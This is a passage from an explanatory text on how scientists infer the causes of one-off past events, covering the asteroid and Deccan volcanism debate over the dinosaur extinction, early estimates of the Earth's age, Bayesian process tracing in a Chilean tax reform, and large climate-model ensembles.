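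Cornwallis and Griffin describe research that went beyond the tree by testing ancient enzymes in the laboratory. Coal formation declined about 300 million years ago, and evolutionary trees suggest that fungi acquired enzymes for breaking down lignin, the tough material in wood, at roughly the same time. To test whether these enzymes could have caused the decline, researchers reconstructed ancient versions, produced them in bacteria and measured how well they broke down wood. Whether they did also depends on evidence in the rocks, including whether the swamps where coal formed were disappearing anyway.

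## Independent traces of one past event in geology

Geologists infer events in the distant past from traces, which are present-day effects that can serve as evidence of those events, such as a bed of volcanic ash or a fossil. They have no second Earth for comparison and no frozen samples from which to rerun an event. A single trace usually has several possible explanations, so geologists look for agreement between traces of different kinds.

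The philosopher William Whewell called such agreement the consilience of inductions. In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), he argued that we should trust a theory much more if it explains, without any adjustment, facts of a different kind from those it was designed for. Newton's law of gravity, for example, accounted for both the orbits of the planets and a slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell thought that a false theory needs a new assumption for each new class of facts. Some chemists who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston had to suppose, once they weighed the products, that phlogiston had negative weight.

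Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that turned out to be false. Scientists now use the word more broadly, for agreement between lines of evidence that could have gone wrong in different ways. Fisch's *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* argues that Whewell meant something considerably different.

### How geologists inferred an asteroid impact

About 66 million years ago, roughly three quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. A thin layer of clay in the rocks marks the boundary between the Cretaceous period and the Paleogene that followed. Before 1980, palaeontologists had proposed climate change, volcanic eruptions, disease, a nearby exploding star and a meteorite, among other causes, but many suspected that nobody would ever know which was right.

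Luis and Walter Alvarez were trying to work out how long the clay had taken to settle when they found that it contained far more iridium than expected. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core with the iron when the planet formed. Asteroids left over from the formation of the solar system usually contain more. Other researchers found the same excess around the world, with levels 1,000 times normal at some North American sites.

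Volcanoes can also bring iridium up from deep in the Earth, and at about the same time, huge eruptions were covering western India with the lava fields now called the Deccan Traps. The iridium therefore had two main explanations, an impact and the eruptions. Then researchers found that the clay contained quartz grains with criss-crossing sets of parallel fractures, which form only under enormous pressure. Geologists knew of such "shocked" quartz only from meteorite craters and nuclear test sites, and fieldwork failed to show that eruptions produce it.

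Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, considers this sequence typical of historical science. Researchers find a puzzling set of traces, propose rival common causes for them, and search for a smoking gun, Cleland's term for a further trace that one rival explains better than the others. A smoking gun rarely settles a question alone, and in this case the iridium and the quartz were convincing together.

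The two traces had persuaded most geologists before anyone identified the Chicxulub crater on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula in 1991. More recent work has helped identify the object. According to Scientific American's *We Know the Origins of the Asteroid That Killed the Dinosaurs*, isotopes of another metal, ruthenium, showed that the metal came from a carbon-rich asteroid and not from volcanoes. *A Rare, Distant Space Rock Killed The Dinosaurs* (Irving, 2026) describes a comparison of nickel from five boundary sites and 11 meteorites. The best match was a rare group of meteorites called CO chondrites.

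### Whether enough traces survive

Cleland also argues that historical scientists can reasonably expect to find smoking guns. Her argument has three premises:

1. Most events have many different effects. An explosive eruption produces ash, broken rock, magma and a large crater.
2. Physical processes rarely reverse these effects. Volcanoes never swallow all their debris again, and ripples on a pond do not shrink back to the point where the stone fell in.
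3. A small part of the effects is enough to identify the event. Geologists can infer an eruption from any of a vast number of small collections of its remains.

If so, a surprising combination of traces is more likely to have one common cause than several unrelated ones, and further traces of that cause probably exist. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of overdetermination because it does not apply to the future. In *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, Cleland (2012) points out that geologists are confident that a huge eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago but struggle to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius, because too many conditions have to be right for it to happen.

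Derek Turner objected in his 2007 book *Making Prehistory* that geological processes also destroy information. Rocks erode or melt, and the sea floor sinks back into the Earth. If the traces that would have distinguished two explanations are gone, the likelihood ratio for the remaining traces is 1, and researchers can never determine which explanation is better supported. Cleland's premises allow for this, because they make it likely that a large event leaves some recognisable trace, but not that a useful trace survives for every question about the event.

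However, it is hard to know when a tie between rival hypotheses is permanent. Turner predicted that scientists would probably never learn what colour dinosaurs were, but he admitted he was wrong after researchers found that microscopic structures in fossil feathers preserve evidence of colour.

The loss of traces also explains why finding a trace can count for much more than failing to find it. Suppose geologists would have a 30% chance of finding the crater if an asteroid caused the boundary layer, since the asteroid would probably have landed in the sea, and a 1% chance of finding an unrelated crater of the right size and age if something else caused the layer. The likelihood ratio for an impact is then 0.30/0.01 = 30 if they find a crater, and 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, if they do not. Researchers who trace causes within a single case distinguish four evidential tests, partly by how much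 finding the evidence counts compared with failing to find it.

For this reason, Cleland regards most predictions in historical science as educated guesses about where to look. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, replies that this view of prediction is too narrow, and that much historical research involves no smoking gun. For example, animals that lived just after a mass extinction tend to be smaller than those that lived before it. No single fossil could establish that pattern, so palaeontologists look for it in large collections.

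Evidence about one past event can also come from another. Currie's *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* gives the example of sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Their bones suggest that they grew from 5 kg to about 50 tonnes in around 20 years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded animal of that size would need an enormous amount of food, and a 5-tonne elephant already spends 16 hours a day feeding. Sauropods' necks let them reach more food with less movement, and they swallowed plants without chewing. Evidence that they could eat so much makes it more plausible that they were warm-blooded, and vice versa.

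Currie applies the same reasoning to the ice that may have covered the Earth before animals diversified in the Cambrian period. The ancestors of those animals must have survived the freeze, which suggests that some open water remained. Such arguments depend on a good theory of how the two events are connected. They also make it easy to count evidence twice. If an investigator infers from the growth of sauropods that they were warm-blooded, and from this that they ate a great deal, the inference about their eating adds no support for warm-bloodedness, although separate evidence about how they fed would.

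### Whether the impact caused the extinction

An asteroid could have hit the Earth without killing the dinosaurs. The traces that show an impact are mostly different from those that connect it to the extinction.

| Trace | Bearing on whether an asteroid struck | Bearing on whether the impact caused the extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium, ruthenium and nickel in the clay | Strong evidence | Relevant mainly through its timing |
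| Shocked quartz and tiny glassy spheres | Strong evidence | Relevant mainly through its timing |
| Chicxulub crater | Strong evidence | Indicates the date and scale of the damage |
| Ammonite fossils just below the clay | Little | These animals were still alive shortly before the impact |
| Fern spores in place of flowering-plant pollen | Little | Something suddenly devastated the vegetation |

In the early 1980s, researchers could not tell from the fossils whether the extinctions took a few years or 10,000 years or more. Some groups also seemed to have declined before the impact. Peter Ward looked for ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, in cliffs on the Spanish coast and found none within 10 metres of the boundary. He suspected that they had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. He then searched a short distance away in France and found plenty within a metre of the boundary.

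Gaps like the one in Spain can be misleading, because they can appear even when a species was doing well until the end. If a species leaves one fossil per 5 metres of rock on average, its highest fossil will typically lie about 5 metres below the level at which it died out, even if the extinction took only a day. Plants provided more detailed evidence. Flowering-plant pollen is abundant right up to the boundary, and fern spores replace it above. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980.

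In 2013, Paul Renne and colleagues showed that the asteroid impact and the extinction of the dinosaurs took place within about 32,000 years of each other. If impacts of this size happen at random, once every 100 million years on average, the probability that one would fall within 32,000 years of an unrelated extinction is 64,000/100,000,000, or about 1 in 1,600. Cleland notes that palaeontologists stopped taking disease seriously as an explanation after 1980, although an epidemic could have killed the dinosaurs whether or not an asteroid struck. The timing still counts against disease, because if disease caused the extinction, the impact happened close to it by coincidence.

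The eruptions in India overlapped with the extinction too, but they lasted far longer, so a chance overlap is less surprising. If such an episode occurs every 25 million years and lasts 700,000 years, an unrelated extinction has about a 1 in 36 chance of falling within one.

Other extinctions make volcanoes seem a more plausible cause of this one. Keller (2014) points out that four of the five largest mass extinctions coincided with huge eruptions, and EARTH Magazine's *Impact or eruptions* adds that geologists have linked no other mass extinction to a major impact. But several other large lava fields formed without a mass extinction. These comparisons affect how likely each explanation seems at the start. To judge this case, researchers also need to know what the Deccan eruptions did and when.

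### The volcanic explanation today

Researchers disagree about how much of the Deccan lava erupted before the extinction. *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Sprain, Renne and colleagues) estimates that about 75% of it erupted afterwards. *U-Pb constraints on pulsed eruption of the Deccan Traps* (Schoene and colleagues, 2019) uses a different dating method and identifies four pulses, with the highest eruption rates before and after the extinction.

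Kale, Upasani and colleagues (2025) recalculated the volume of the Deccan lava and concluded that the eruptions caused the end-Cretaceous extinction. According to *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), their results place about 70% of the lava in the 300,000 years before the extinction. That share depends on where in the lava a team places the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary and how it estimates the volume of each layer.

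The eruptions' effect on the climate is a more direct test, because lava in India could not have killed plankton on the other side of the world. *Study appears to rule out volcanic burps as causing dino die-offs* (Science News Explores) reports that Pincelli Hull's team compared five possible eruption schedules with temperatures recorded in deep-sea sediment. Only two schedules fitted, and in one of them most of the eruptions came several hundred thousand years before the boundary. *Massive volcanic eruptions did not cause the extinction of dinosaurs* (Utrecht University) reports that temperatures had returned to their earlier level before the asteroid struck.

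The eruptions also seem to have changed temperatures less than the impact did. *Short- and Long-term carbon cycle and climate responses* (2025) puts the warming from the eruptions at about 2°C and the cooling after the impact at 10°C or more. Eruptions can also cool the Earth, as Pinatubo did, but the droplets that cause the cooling soon fall out of the air. *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions* (2025) found that in one part of the lava sequence, eruptions occurred about every 3,000 years, too far apart for prolonged cooling.

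The evidence therefore favours the impact as the main cause, as an international review also concluded in 2010. Whether the eruptions contributed is less certain, and *Tellurium Anomalies Reveal Peak Eruption Rates of Deccan Volcanism* (Baumann, Regelous and colleagues, 2025) still describes their role as debated. The impact might have killed fewer species if the eruptions had not already put them under stress, in which case both were causes. Rocks cannot show what the impact would have done without the eruptions, so researchers have to estimate it with models. In the modelling described in Eos, a long "impact winter" was the main driver of the dinosaurs' extinction.

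Researchers also disagree about how the impact killed so many animals. AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026) describes calculations in which dust made the heat from falling debris 3.5 times as intense, enough to start forest fires within hours. The same dust would then have blocked sunlight for years. The clay layer and the crater are consistent with both fire and darkness as explanations. Traces of fires around the world would support the fire explanation, but so far the best evidence of fires comes from North America.

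### When independent evidence is not independent

Currie explains why agreement between different methods is persuasive. If the hypothesis is false, all the methods must have gone wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely unless their errors are connected.

Suppose two findings each have a 50% probability if a hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The ratio for the pair is 100 if their errors are independent under both hypotheses, but only 10 if the second finding merely repeats the first, like another photograph of the same rash. Even a small chance of repetition makes a large difference. If there is a 10% chance that the second repeats the first, the combined ratio is

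0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / [0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)] ≈ 38.

Finding iridium at a hundred sites shows that the layer is worldwide. But if volcanoes could spread iridium worldwide, the hundredth site would do no more than the first to rule them out. Shocked quartz adds more because being wrong about the source of the iridium would not explain the fractures in the quartz.

### The age of the Earth in 1900

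Around 1900, several methods seemed to agree on the age of the Earth. The physicist Lord Kelvin assumed that it had begun as molten rock and cooled by conduction. The temperature then rises with depth at a rate *G*, which falls as the planet ages:

t = T²/(πκG²),

where *t* is the age, *T* the starting temperature and κ a measure of how readily heat spreads through rock. In 1862 Kelvin used a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of one degree for every 27 metres of depth, and got 98 million years. Later measurements of how rock melts led him to lower the figure. John Joly divided the amount of sodium in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year. Charles Walcott divided the thickness of layered rocks by the rate at which sediment settles.

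| Method | Estimated age | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling (Kelvin, 1897) | 20–40 million years | Hot rock deep in the Earth flows and carries heat upwards |
| Salt in the sea (Joly, 1899) | 80–90 million years | Sodium also leaves the sea |
| Thickness of sediment (Walcott, 1893) | About 55 million years | Much of the record is missing |

The Earth is about 4,540 million years old, so these estimates were between 50 and 230 times too low. They relied on different measurements and contained different errors, but all the errors made the Earth seem younger. Joly's calculation was like estimating how long a tap has been running from the water in a bath with the plug out. He and Walcott both assumed that material accumulates steadily, but the Earth continually recycles it.

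The investigators also knew each other's results. Rates of sedimentation vary so much that Archibald Geikie's calculation in 1892 gave a range of 73 to 680 million years. A geologist who had heard Kelvin's figure could easily choose a rate that produced a similar one.

This is a counterexample to Whewell's claim, at least in the broad sense of consilience. In one of his own examples, Thomas Young obtained nearly the same wavelength of light from two different phenomena. Estimates that differ by a factor of up to four or five are much weaker evidence than Young's close agreement, but they still gave geologists false confidence.

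Radioactivity provided a way to date rocks without estimating a rate of cooling or sedimentation. If a mineral contained no lead when it formed, and all its lead has come from uranium, its age is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P),

where *P* is the number of uranium atoms left, *D* the number of lead atoms they have produced, and λ the rate of decay. Heat and pressure in the Earth hardly affect this rate. In 1907 Bertram Boltwood published ages of up to 2.2 billion years, and in 1956 Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to date the Earth to about 4.55 billion. Radioactivity also heats the Earth, but leaving out this heat was not Kelvin's main mistake. John Perry had already pointed out in 1895 that the planet could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior.

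Uranium dating can go wrong too, for example when lead escapes from a crystal. Geologists can often detect this because uranium has two long-lived isotopes, which decay at different rates into different isotopes of lead. Suppose a crystal is 4.47 billion years old and has just lost half of its lead. One uranium isotope gives an age of 2.6 billion years and the other 3.8 billion. Both measurements come from the same crystal and are affected by the same loss, but the loss changes the two ages by different amounts, so agreement between them is good evidence that the crystal has kept its lead.

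### Exceptions to the value of variety

The general principle, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2002 that this is not always true when nobody knows whether the methods that produced the evidence are reliable.

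Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it answers "yes" at random 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the same method answers "yes" twice, the likelihood ratio is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2²)/(0.9 × 0.2²) ≈ 3.8.

If two different methods of this sort answer "yes" once each, the ratio is only

[(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2)]² ≈ 2.4.

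Repeating the same method is better here because a method that gives random results would probably have given conflicting ones. Two "yes" results from one method therefore make it more likely that the method works. This advantage disappears if the methods are more likely to be reliable to begin with. If each method has a 50% chance of being reliable, the ratio is 26 for the same method used twice and 36 for two different methods.

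The result also depends on how a bad method fails. Suppose an unreliable method gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, as a miscalibrated instrument might. Repeating it then leaves the ratio at 1.6, while using two different methods still gives 2.4. The errors about the Earth's age persisted in this way, since Joly would have got much the same answer if he had measured the salt in the sea again. François Claveau and Olivier Grenier later found exceptions to the thesis whatever the probability that the sources are reliable, and concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb.

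## Process tracing: testing causal explanations within one case

Historians and political scientists often know exactly what happened in a case and still disagree about why. Process tracing is a way to settle such disagreements. The investigator works out the intermediate steps through which a proposed cause would have led to the outcome, and checks each one against the record of the case. Humphreys and Jacobs (2023), in *Integrated Inferences*, use the term more broadly, for any attempt to answer a causal question about a single case with data from that case.

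Suppose a charity sends leaflets about corruption to every household in a town, and six months later the mayor publishes the town's accounts for the first time. If the leaflets were responsible, people must have read and believed them, some of those people must have put pressure on the mayor, and the mayor must have given in to it. Letters, complaints and minutes of meetings may show whether these things happened.

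### The four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such evidence. They differ in how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true and if it is false. The table gives an example of each, with the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
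|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

A true explanation should nearly always pass a hoop test, but a false one may pass too. If the leaflets worked, complaints to the town hall almost certainly rose. They might have risen anyway, because the local newspaper was also writing about corruption. With the probabilities in the table, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or 1.6, if complaints rose and 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, if they didn't. An investigator who started out 50% confident in the explanation would end up 61% confident after finding a rise, or 11% confident after finding none.

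The smoking gun is named after a murder suspect found holding a recently fired weapon, according to the evaluation website BetterEvaluation. (Cleland uses the term more loosely.) Here it might be minutes in which the mayor tells colleagues that the leaflets have left no choice. Politicians seldom put such things in writing, so the minutes probably wouldn't exist even if the explanation were true. Finding them gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.02 = 15 and raises the probability of the explanation from 50% to 94%. Failing to find them gives a ratio of 0.7/0.98, or 0.71, and lowers the probability only to 42%.

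Missing evidence counts only if the investigator would have found it had it existed. The *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British centre for research on higher education, uses an example from Bennett and Checkel in which someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that the pocket is empty. But if a mayor's staff destroy all minutes after a month, the absence of older minutes is equally likely under either explanation being compared, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

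Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider the four categories unnecessary, because evidence varies by degree. They measure its weight in decibels, as engineers measure sound:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio).

Using weights, we can add pieces of evidence together instead of multiplying their ratios. Fairfield and Charman regard about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. They criticise a published example of a smoking gun whose probabilities, 0.2 and 0.05, give only 6 decibels. The mayor's minutes would give 12 decibels.

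### Why the Chilean right gave up a tax break

An appendix to that article, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), applies the method to a case from Fairfield's research. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax break for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had always defended the tax break. But a presidential election was coming, and Catholic bishops had made inequality an issue. When Lavín, the right's candidate, blamed inequality on the government, President Lagos challenged the opposition to stop talking and help abolish the tax break within 24 hours. The opposition voted for abolition.

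Fairfield's explanation is that the challenge worked because the right feared losing votes if it refused. The appendix compares this with three rivals:

- Chile's stable institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate.
- The tax break had mattered less to the right's wealthy supporters since 1998, when a reform closed it to newcomers.
- The right was simply following the material interests of the median voter, as some economic models predict.

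For each of six clues, Fairfield and Charman estimated its probability under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how many times less probable it would be under the others. For example, they gave a 5% chance that a right-wing deputy would admit to an interviewer that the party had backed the reform reluctantly, to protect its candidate. The chance was low even if this was the real reason, because the admission was embarrassing. They put the chance at 0.005% if the real reason was institutions. The table shows the likelihood ratios in favour of Fairfield's explanation.

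| Clue | Against institutions | Against the shrinking tax break | Against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked abolition several times since 1990 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business after 2001 had failed | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| An adviser to the right said legislators feared losing votes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
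| Lavín's advisers compared the bill to an electoral trap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| The deputy's admission | 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 |
| All six multiplied | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The likelihood ratios depend on the rival explanation. The right's earlier resistance is hard to reconcile with the influence of institutions that had not changed since, but it fits a tax break that was gradually losing its value. The median-voter explanation predicts the fear of losing votes.

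Even a sceptic who initially thought each rival 100,000 times as likely as Fairfield's explanation would end up favouring hers by about 3 million to 1. These odds are extraordinarily high for a handful of interviews and newspaper reports, and they depend on how the investigators judged each ratio.

### Deriving the weight of a clue from a model

Humphreys and Jacobs derive the weights from a causal model, which specifies what can affect what. The model implies a list of all the ways a case might respond, called causal types. The table of responses to aspirin near the beginning is a simple example. The investigator gives each type a prior probability, rules out the types the evidence contradicts, and calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to types in which the cause made the difference. For population A, these steps give the 0.6 probability that aspirin cured Ann.

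*Process tracing*, an online chapter that accompanies the book, applies a model to countries with low inequality that became democratic. In the model, high inequality can lead to mass protest, which promotes democracy, but it can also make elites resist democracy. International pressure can promote democracy too. The probability that low inequality was the cause in such a country is 44%. It rises to 62% if there was no international pressure and falls to 34% if there was. Learning about protest changes it less, to 48% without protest and 39% with it. An investigator with time to check only one of the two can therefore expect to learn more by checking for international pressure.

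These figures follow from the model's assumptions alone, and the chapter acknowledges that stating assumptions does not justify them. Data from many cases can help justify them. The chapter simulates 1,000 cases in which one factor determines whether another can have an effect. We can picture this as a job-training course in towns with and without a bus service. In towns with a bus, half of the people find work only if they take the course, and the other half find it anyway. In towns without one, nobody finds work. The analysis does not assume at the start that buses matter. After the 1,000 cases, the estimated probability that the course would help a person is 50% in a town with a bus and 4% in a town without one. The bus service can now be used as a hoop test whose weight comes from data. Applying the test to a new person requires that the person be exchangeable with the 1,000.

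Confirming every step in a causal chain may only slightly strengthen the case that the first event caused the last. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, imagine a row of 121 dominoes. Each has a 99.5% chance of falling if its neighbour falls and a 0.5% chance if it does not. Somebody knocks over the first domino, and later the last one is down. The probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46%. Finding any domino in between still standing would rule out the first as the cause. Finding the second domino down hardly changes the minimum probability, while finding the middle one down raises it to 50%. Finding all 119 dominoes in between down raises it to only about 55%, because each of the 120 links carries a small chance that the next domino would have fallen anyway.

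Intermediate steps can therefore provide hoop tests, but usually not smoking guns. The most persuasive Chilean clues are instead the deputy's admission about what the party would have done without the election, and the earlier refusals, which show what the same parties did when nobody had issued such a challenge.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the Bayesian version can object that investigators will choose probabilities that favour their own explanation. Fairfield and Charman concede that nobody can assign these probabilities unambiguously. They checked theirs by going through the six clues again in a different order, which should not affect the result. For some hypotheses the two results initially differed by several orders of magnitude, and they adjusted both sets of probabilities until the results agreed. The final agreement therefore shows only that the probabilities are consistent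 with one another.

They also tested how much the result depends on the exact numbers. When they divided most of the ratios by 50 and cut the ratio for the government's statements to 2, a reader who began with no preference would still favour Fairfield's explanation over the median-voter explanation by about 11,000 to 1. The sceptic who began at 100,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation would now favour the median-voter explanation by about 9 to 1. A reader with no initial preference can therefore accept the conclusion without trusting the exact figures.

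Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, defends the approach by citing Humphreys's remark that researchers had to make these judgements anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them visible. Fairfield and Charman think its main value is showing where two scholars disagree. The approach is laborious. The appendix on this one reform is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

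A list of rival explanations may also leave out the true one. Adding "none of the above" does not help much, because such a vague alternative gives no definite probability for the evidence. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove would be surprising if the killer were a stranger, but not if the killer were the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

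Fairfield and Charman's Chilean analysis assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum*, points to work by Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. Fairfield and Charman handle such cases by treating each combination as a further hypothesis. One combination is that the challenge succeeded only because the tax break had already lost much of its value. This hypothesis would predict all six clues about as well as Fairfield's explanation does, so the clues could hardly distinguish the two, however strongly they count against the original three rivals.

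The clues may not be independent. Fairfield and Charman counted the statements by Lagos and the finance official as one clue because the two men had probably discussed the matter. They also allowed for the chance that newspaper stories had influenced the deputy, treating his admission as five times as probable once the stories had appeared. They had no reliable way to estimate a separate factor for each hypothesis, so they used five for all of them, which left the likelihood ratio unchanged.

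A shared rumour could greatly weaken this evidence. Suppose that, if Fairfield's explanation is false, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a false story about the challenge spread among politicians and that everyone repeated it as readily as if it were true. The four clues about what people said in 2005 and afterwards would then have a combined ratio of at most about 1,000. This would lower the total ratio against the shrinking tax break from 20 trillion to 2 million. The extreme sceptic would end up at 20 to 1 in favour of Fairfield's explanation, which is still good evidence but far from certainty.

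Investigators often think of an explanation after they have seen the outcome and some of the clues. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the explanation or the clues came first, as long as the prior doesn't already reflect the clues. But an explanation tailored to the clues will fit them whether or not it is true. If 200 equally plausible stories could have been tailored to them, each should have a prior of at most 0.5%, and a smoking gun with a likelihood ratio of 15 would raise that to only 7%. TASO repeats Bennett and Checkel's advice that the more an investigator revises an explanation, the more important it is to test new implications of it.

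### What the record says about a rerun

At its best, process tracing can eliminate rival explanations and show how a cause produced an outcome in a particular case. In Chile it supports the claim that, with the rest of the campaign unchanged, the right would have kept the tax break if Lagos had not issued his challenge. It tells us much less about how a rerun of the campaign would turn out. For the same sequence to recur, the bishops would have to speak out, Lavín take up the subject, Lagos respond, the race stay close and the right give way. If each of these had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would occur in about 33% of reruns.

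The record may leave no doubt that all five things happened, but it contains each only once, so it hardly helps to estimate the 80%. It also does not show how often the tax break would have ended some other way, perhaps a few years later when few eligible shares were left. For similar reasons, *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, warns that the method cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. Investigators need other cases or real reruns for that. Reruns are sometimes possible when they trace an AI model's behaviour to its training, because they can restart training from a saved checkpoint.

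## Simulated ensembles of a climate observed once

Nobody can rerun the Earth's weather, but climate scientists can rerun a simulated Earth as often as they can afford to. They use the reruns to divide a climate record into two parts:

x(t) = F(t) + I(t).

Here *x* is a measured quantity, such as the average temperature of a region. *F* is the forced response, the part of the change produced by external causes such as greenhouse gases, eruptions and variations in sunlight. *I* is internal variability, the part produced by the climate system's own dynamics, such as El Niño, which would differ in a rerun. The record contains only the sum. If a region warmed by 2°C, the forced response might have been 2°C, or 3°C offset by 1°C of cooling from internal variability.

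### How a large ensemble works

To make a large ensemble, researchers run one climate model many times with identical external causes but slightly different starting conditions, much as an AI developer might repeat a training run with a new seed. *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes an ensemble of 30 runs, or members. The first started in 1850. The others branched off from it on 1 January 1920, nearly all with air temperatures that differed by about 0.00000000000001°C, the size of a rounding error. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these differences grew, and within weeks each member had its own weather.

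Under a high-emissions scenario, every member of the ensemble warmed by about 5°C between 1920 and 2100, and the totals varied by only about 0.4°C. Regional trends over shorter periods varied much more. From 1979 to 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3°C in one member and cooled by about 3°C in another. Both members had the same greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, so the entire 6°C difference came from internal variability.

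When researchers average the members, the internal fluctuations tend to cancel, so the average estimates *F*. The spread of the members around it shows how large *I* typically is. If *I* has a standard deviation σ, the average of *N* members has a standard error of σ/√N. To distinguish a forced change from zero, this error should be no more than about half of *F*, which requires

N ≈ 4(σ/F)².

A forced trend half as large as σ needs 16 members, and one a tenth as large as σ needs 400. Wills, Battisti and colleagues, in *Pattern Recognition Methods to Separate Forced Responses from Internal Variability*, cite earlier estimates that regional changes over a few decades may need 10 to 40 members or more, especially for rainfall and air pressure. Their method identifies geographical patterns that develop in the same way in every member, and can work with up to ten times fewer members.

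The spread also depends on what the members share at the start. Kay's members began with almost the same ocean, and the deep ocean can retain the effects of its starting state for thousands of years. Some other ensembles start each member from a different ocean state in 1850, which lets more of the climate vary. This is like the difference between replaying the evolution of Lenski's bacteria from a late sample and from the beginning.

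### Fifty-five years of regional weather

Deser, Knutti and colleagues (2012) used 40 runs of an older model to show how much internal variability could affect North America over half a century. The table gives the smallest and largest winter warming from 2005 to 2060 among the runs.

| Area | Smallest warming | Largest warming |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | −0.1°C | 4.1°C |
| United States without Alaska and Hawaii | 0.8°C | 3.4°C |
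| Phoenix | 0.9°C | 2.7°C |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0°C | 2.5°C |
| All the world's land | 2.1°C | 2.5°C |

The range for the United States is wider than the range for Phoenix, although we might expect an average over a whole country to vary less than the temperature of one city. Much of the variability comes from shifts in large-scale winds, which can warm or cool most of the country at once. In members where the United States warmed more than average, other places such as Canada and China warmed less, so the global figure hardly varied.

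Better models would not narrow these ranges much, because nobody can predict internal fluctuations more than about a decade ahead. Deser and colleagues give the example of choosing the diameter of Seattle's storm drains. Winter rainfall there could increase or decrease by 2060 with the same emissions, so engineers have to plan for both.

### The real record as one more member

If a model is accurate, the real climate record should look like another member of its ensemble rather than the ensemble average, because averaging removes most of the internal variability that the real record contains. Suppose regional trends have a standard deviation of 1°C across the ensemble. Even if the ensemble average equals the true forced response, the real trend will typically differ from it by about 1°C. The real trend will typically differ from any single member's by about 1.4°C, because internal variability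 affects both trends.

The appropriate test is whether the real record is statistically distinguishable from the ensemble members. If it is exchangeable with 30 members, its trend is equally likely to take any of the 31 ranks, so it has a 2/31 chance, or about 6%, of falling outside their range. Kay and colleagues found that the slowdown in global warming after the mid-1990s was within the range of their ensemble, towards the lower end. But in both the Southern Ocean and the eastern tropical Pacific, the real cooling was greater than in any member. Either the model was wrong about these regions or 30 members were too few to include such an outcome. A researcher who searches a map of the whole world should also expect to find a few such regions by chance.

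We can divide the difference between the real record and the ensemble average into two parts:

x − average ≈ (F_Earth − F_model) + I_Earth.

The difference between the ensemble average and the observed record is due partly to the model's error and partly to chance. Adding members makes the average more precise but does not reduce either part. Longer records reduce the part due to chance, because internal fluctuations affect trends less over longer periods. In a simulation with no external changes, the largest 10-year trends in global temperature were about twice as large as the largest 20-year trends. Satellite records now cover more than 45 years (Simpson et al., 2025, review in *Science Advances*).

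Before large ensembles existed, researchers usually had only a few runs of each model, and could not tell whether two models disagreed because they worked differently or because of chance. If single runs of different models have a variance σ_S², and members of one model have a variance σ_I², the part due to differences between models is

σ_M² = σ_S² − σ_I².

If single runs of different models have a standard deviation of 1.2°C, and repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of 1.0°C, differences between the models account for a standard deviation of only about 0.7°C. Kay and colleagues compared 34-year winter temperature trends in their single-model ensemble with those in single runs of 38 models. In many regions the spread was about the same, so chance alone could explain the apparent disagreement between models. *Insights from Earth system model initial-condition large ensembles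 and future prospects* (2020) describes a collection of large ensembles from seven models, which lets researchers measure both the spread within each model and the differences between models.

However, σ_M measures only how much the models differ from one another. Many climate models share components, so they are not independent, and a mistake they all make does not add to the spread.

### Thirty methods and ten unlabelled records

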